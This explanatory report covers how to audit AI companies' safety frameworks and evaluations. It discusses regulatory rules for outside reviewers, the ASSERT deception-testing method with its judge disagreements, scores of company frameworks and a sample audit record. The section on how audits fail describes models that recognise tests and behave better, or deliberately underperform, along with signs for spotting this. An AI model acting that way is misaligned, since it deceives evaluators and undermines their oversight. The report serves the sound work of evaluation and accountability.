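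A shared standard also wouldn't make a poor test valid. In the example of the ten models, a regulator could require every company to use set A. No company could then gain by choosing set B, but the two sets would still give different results, and nobody would know which one measured autonomy better. The regulator could instead apply safeguards to any model that either set flagged, which would cover seven of the ten, or only to models that both sets flagged, which would cover two. The right choice depends on whether a missed danger would be worse than an unnecessary safeguard, which task scores don't measure.

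Common wording with a few shared minimum tests seems more realistic than a single common score. Regulators could update the tests more often than the wording, and run the task-swap test on each new version before it took effect to see how many models would change category. For now, such a standard would probably have to come from states, the EU or the companies themselves. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 called for overriding state AI laws and, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards.

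## Carrying out the audit and reporting it

Anyone can do the first two steps of an audit, because laws, company frameworks and system cards are mostly public. A patient outsider can find the clause that creates a duty, compare dated versions of the wording, and match a system card's headings to a policy's categories. To check the tasks, the auditor also needs the tasks themselves, the scoring rules, transcripts of what the model did, and access to the model to rerun a test or try a second set of tasks. For a released model, a paid account may give enough access, though it won't include versions without safeguards. Finding out who made a decision, and on what evidence, usually depends on the company's cooperation or a regulator's powers.

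Starting with the steps that take the least work makes sense. According to a summary by UK AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends that evaluators who are short of time or access first work out which decision a result will inform. An auditor who finds that no duty depends on a label does not need the transcripts.

The reason for hiring a reviewer also matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for third-party assessments: confirming a company's claims, adding an independent method, and supplementing the company's expertise. A reviewer hired only to confirm claims could rerun the coding tasks from the invented case, get 70% again, and endorse the result without considering whether the tasks measure autonomy.

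### What current rules ask of reviewers

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does the most for outside evaluators. Unless an exemption applies, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risk. It must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them relevant information, such as past test results, and enough time, which the Code sets at 20 business days or more for most evaluations. A signatory can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

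The signatory's Model Report to the EU's AI Office must explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. It must also include any available reports by those evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

The Code does not require evaluators to compare a test's name with its tasks. The closest provision requires methods to be appropriate for the risk, and an evaluator could raise a mismatch under it. But an evaluator who ran a company's tests carefully and reported the scores would probably meet all the Code's requirements.

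The AI Office could make the comparison itself. The European Commission's powers to demand information and access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Draft rules would extend that access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever a provider's employees can use, the Future of Life Institute (2026) reported in April. With that access, officials could choose and run a second set of tasks themselves.

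California gives reviewers much less. Under the State of California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must disclose how far they took part in assessing each new frontier model. The statute gives third parties no right of access and sets no minimum role for them, so a developer could comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators took part. The ban on materially false or misleading statements would help only after someone had noticed a mismatch. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could at least check it later.

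Anthropic's policy comes closest to requiring a check that an evaluation's name matches its tasks. External reviewers must comment on whether a risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. A mismatch would be a flaw in the reasoning, though the policy doesn't mention it. A separate review, roughly once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so the company could pass it with a badly named test.

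The policy requires a full external review only for heavily redacted reports on models past its automated research threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can request one at other times. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

A reviewer with a broad brief can raise the question of fit unprompted. For its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It then criticised the staff survey as evidence for the conclusion, which is a criticism of fit. But a less experienced reviewer might not think to raise it. Adding one sentence to each set of rules would help: "State whether the tasks fit the written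 description of the threshold, and name any part of it that they leave out."

### California's yearly review of definitions

SB 53 requires a regular review of some of its definitions, but not of the terms that a label could affect. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the law regulates.

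The department has not been told to review the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", and "deceptive techniques" has no definition to update. The review could change the compute threshold, but the meaning of "deceptive" will probably depend on regulators, courts or new legislation.

### From a vague word to a test

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, offer a way to make the path from a word to a score visible. Their software, which Microsoft researchers released in August, ties each result to a written record of the choices behind it. It works in five steps:

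1. Researchers describe a behaviour and a setting in plain words. An AI model drafts a detailed definition, which the researchers edit.
2. The software turns the definition into a rubric that specifies what evidence a judge needs for each kind of violation.
3. Researchers choose the situations to cover, and an AI model writes test cases for them.
4. Another AI model plays the user and talks to the model under test.
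5. An AI judge marks each conversation, and the software calculates the share that complied with the rubric.

The settings for all five steps go into one file, so another team can change a single choice and run the test again.

The worked example is deception in conversation. Fogliato and colleagues defined it as a misrepresentation that could affect a user's understanding or decision. A model misrepresents something if it contradicts the documents and tool results supplied for the test, or claims more certainty than they support. The researchers rejected a definition based on intent because a transcript can't reveal intent, and one limited to plainly false statements because it would miss misleading omissions.

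Like the Code's definition, this one doesn't require intent. It fits SB 53's incident clause poorly, because that clause covers only deception of the developer. A company that cited the resulting score as evidence about such incidents would be using the same word in a different sense.

The rubric has six forbidden behaviours, such as claiming to have run code that the model never ran, and four desirable ones, such as admitting uncertainty when the evidence is weak. The researchers combined each forbidden behaviour with four kinds of situation, including one in which the user states something false, and used five cases for each combination, for a total of 120 conversations (6 × 4 × 5). Another copy of GPT-5.5 judged that GPT-5.5 complied in 82% of them.

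Fogliato and colleagues then varied the set-up while keeping the definition fixed. When they generated new conversations from the same cases, the rate ranged from 82% to 87%, so differences of less than five percentage points mean little. The rate rose above 90% when GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Grok 4.3, and also when they required clearer evidence of a violation. It fell to about 80% when they accepted any plausible evidence.

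The judge had the largest effect. The table gives the percentage of conversations that complied, with each model's 120 conversations held constant across judges.

| Model tested | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

A policy that blocked any model scoring below 75% would block Opus only if GPT-5.5 were the judge, and Grok if the judge were either GPT-5.5 or Opus. It would never block GPT-5.5. Two of the three judges also ranked themselves first, which is a good reason not to let a company's model judge itself.

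Judges with similar totals can still disagree about individual conversations. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges differed by only two points on GPT-5.5's conversations, but they gave opposite verdicts on 26 of the 120. When both flagged the same conversation, they mostly agreed on what was wrong with it. They disagreed mainly about whether a conversation contained any deception, so even a page-long definition had not settled what counts as deception.

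The length of the rubric matters too, because one violation is enough to fail a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags each criterion with probability α, and the errors are independent, an honest conversation fails with probability:

*1 − (1 − α)^k*

Here *k* is the number of criteria that apply. With α at 2%, an honest model would fail about 10% of conversations under five criteria and 18% under ten. A company that split its criteria more finely would appear to have a less honest model.

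In this method, AI models write the cases, play the user and judge the results, so they may share blind spots. The rate applies only to the test conversations, so running more of them wouldn't show how often the model misleads real customers.

### Scoring the promises instead

ASSERT examines one measurement closely but does not consider what depends on it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead scored what companies promise. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and wording such as "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

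Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and the scores are for older documents. Anthropic, for instance, has since replaced the policy that the researchers scored.

In risk analysis and evaluation, the group that covers thresholds, the best practices combined would have scored only 39%, the lowest such score of any group. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, so an auditor will often find no published cut-off.

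Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could score well on thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. The method can also reward a label that has little effect. OpenAI got the highest score for covering known risks, partly because it divided autonomy into what the study calls "tracked subcategories", including long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. In OpenAI's framework, these are research categories with no thresholds.

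The scores are still useful for choosing what to audit first. Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check individual judgements. This helps in cases such as G42's framework, which came third and which SaferAI had helped to write.

### A one-page audit record

An audit record should connect the promise to the measurement. The example below has nine fields and a finding. It audits one label in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy using evidence that was public in early December 2026.

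| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Obtain a full external review if a model crosses the threshold and the public risk report is significantly redacted. This is company policy, and Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate documents. |
| Label | "Automated R&D in key domains" |
| Definition | AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI |
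| Source of the wording | Anthropic's 2025 threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, which it redefined in February 2026 and clarified in April and July |
| Tasks | No fixed set. Evidence includes an internal index of benchmark scores, staff surveys and company records, all about AI research. |
| Validity evidence | Mixed. METR found the February argument inadequately supported. Its October review estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with an interval of 1.3 to 3. |
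| Cut-off | Double the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automation and likely to lead to more acceleration; or replacing all research staff at up to five times the cost |
| Decision-maker | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Task swap | Impossible with public data. The central estimate is at the cut-off, so a different index could plausibly change the outcome. |
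| Finding | The decision depends on expert judgement. The public record is too thin to tell whether the label affects it. |

The completed form shows that the label covers research in several fields, while Anthropic's evaluations "for now" cover only AI research. Anthropic explains that AI research suits current models' strengths, is easier to assess, and could speed up all the other dangers. AI research is a reasonable place to start, but a model that was excellent at weapons research and mediocre at AI research would fit the definition without reaching either cut-off.

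Two people should fill in the record separately before comparing entries, since they may well disagree about validity. They should also state what access they had and who paid them. *Audit Cards* (2025), a reporting template based on a review of 25 papers, has headings for who did the evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access they had, how they protected the evaluation's integrity, and who reviewed it. The template is better than the record above for describing an evaluation, but less useful for showing what depends on it.

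### Logging renamed and removed labels

Each record needs a change log, because a duty can disappear when a company reorganises its headings. The entries below cover Anthropic's change to version 3.0 in February 2026, as described by GovAI.

| Old label | Change | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4, automating an entry-level researcher | Removed as a separate threshold | Anthropic no longer promises an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Some promises make sense only if competitors match them |
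| AI R&D-5, dramatic acceleration | Became the single automated research threshold | A strong safety argument is now a recommendation for the whole industry | Same |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Split into novel and non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons no longer have a threshold | None |
| Cyber operations | Removed | Anthropic no longer lists a capability that it had been assessing without a formal threshold | None |

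The log should also record when a label stays the same but its meaning changes, because a search for the label would miss the change. Google kept the heading of its threshold for machine-learning research between versions 2 and 3 of its framework. But Stelling and colleagues noted that version 3 dropped the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress and referred only to "historical rates".

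Signatories of the Code must keep a log of this kind, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. The AI Office receives the log, but the public may see only a summary. If the reasons aren't published, outsiders can hardly tell whether a change reflects something the company learned or weakens a promise it made.

### How audits fail

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information, and that when they don't, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication. Common signs of selective access are a very short timetable or an evidence list that contains only what the company offered. Reviewers can expose it by publishing what they requested and what the company refused. Access has improved in some cases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic,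 Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier reviews.

Redaction can leave readers unable to check a conclusion. The sign of this is a missing number that the argument depends on. Some redactions are legitimate, and in a pilot review METR (2025) found Anthropic's justified on balance. Anthropic's policy has a good safeguard, which requires reviewers to report whether any redacted material is important to their disagreements with the company. Readers still have to trust the reviewer, but they know whether the missing evidence matters.

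A developer's choice of tests can mislead even a reviewer who reads its full report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted report and found the evidence generally clear, but any reviewer of a company's own case starts with the evidence the company selected. The auditor should compare each system card with the previous one and ask about any test that has disappeared. A dated test plan also helps, because it shows whether the company chose its tests before it saw the scores.

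Some models can recognise a test and behave better, or deliberately do worse, than in real use. Signs include reasoning that mentions an evaluation, failures on tasks much easier than others the model completes, and misconduct that appears in company logs but never appeared in tests. The Code counts deliberate underperformance as deception and requires signatories to minimise the risk of it. Swapping the tasks may not reveal the problem, because if a model recognises both sets, the two results may match perfectly even though both are wrong.

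### Does publishing tasks spoil them?

Testers have good reasons to keep tasks secret. A published test may end up in training data, and later models may then memorise the answers. Tasks about weapons could also help someone build one. Most of an audit can be done without publishing every task. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a post that UK AISI also summarises, recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and details of how to defeat safeguards. In the invented case, a reader who knew only that all twenty coding tasks had clear instructions and ended within an hour could see that the tasks left out much of what autonomy involves.

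Evaluators can give the tasks themselves to a reviewer or regulator in confidence. The Code also prohibits signatories from training models, without permission, on the inputs or outputs of tests that outside evaluators run after a release.

Another option is to publish the definition and rubric, generate new cases for each round, and release them afterwards. ASSERT makes this fairly easy, but new cases add noise, and GPT-5.5's rate varied by five points even when the cases stayed the same. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the published rubric. That training would do some good if it made the model more honest with real users. If the model learned only to avoid the six forbidden behaviours, a second rubric written from the same definition might reveal that.
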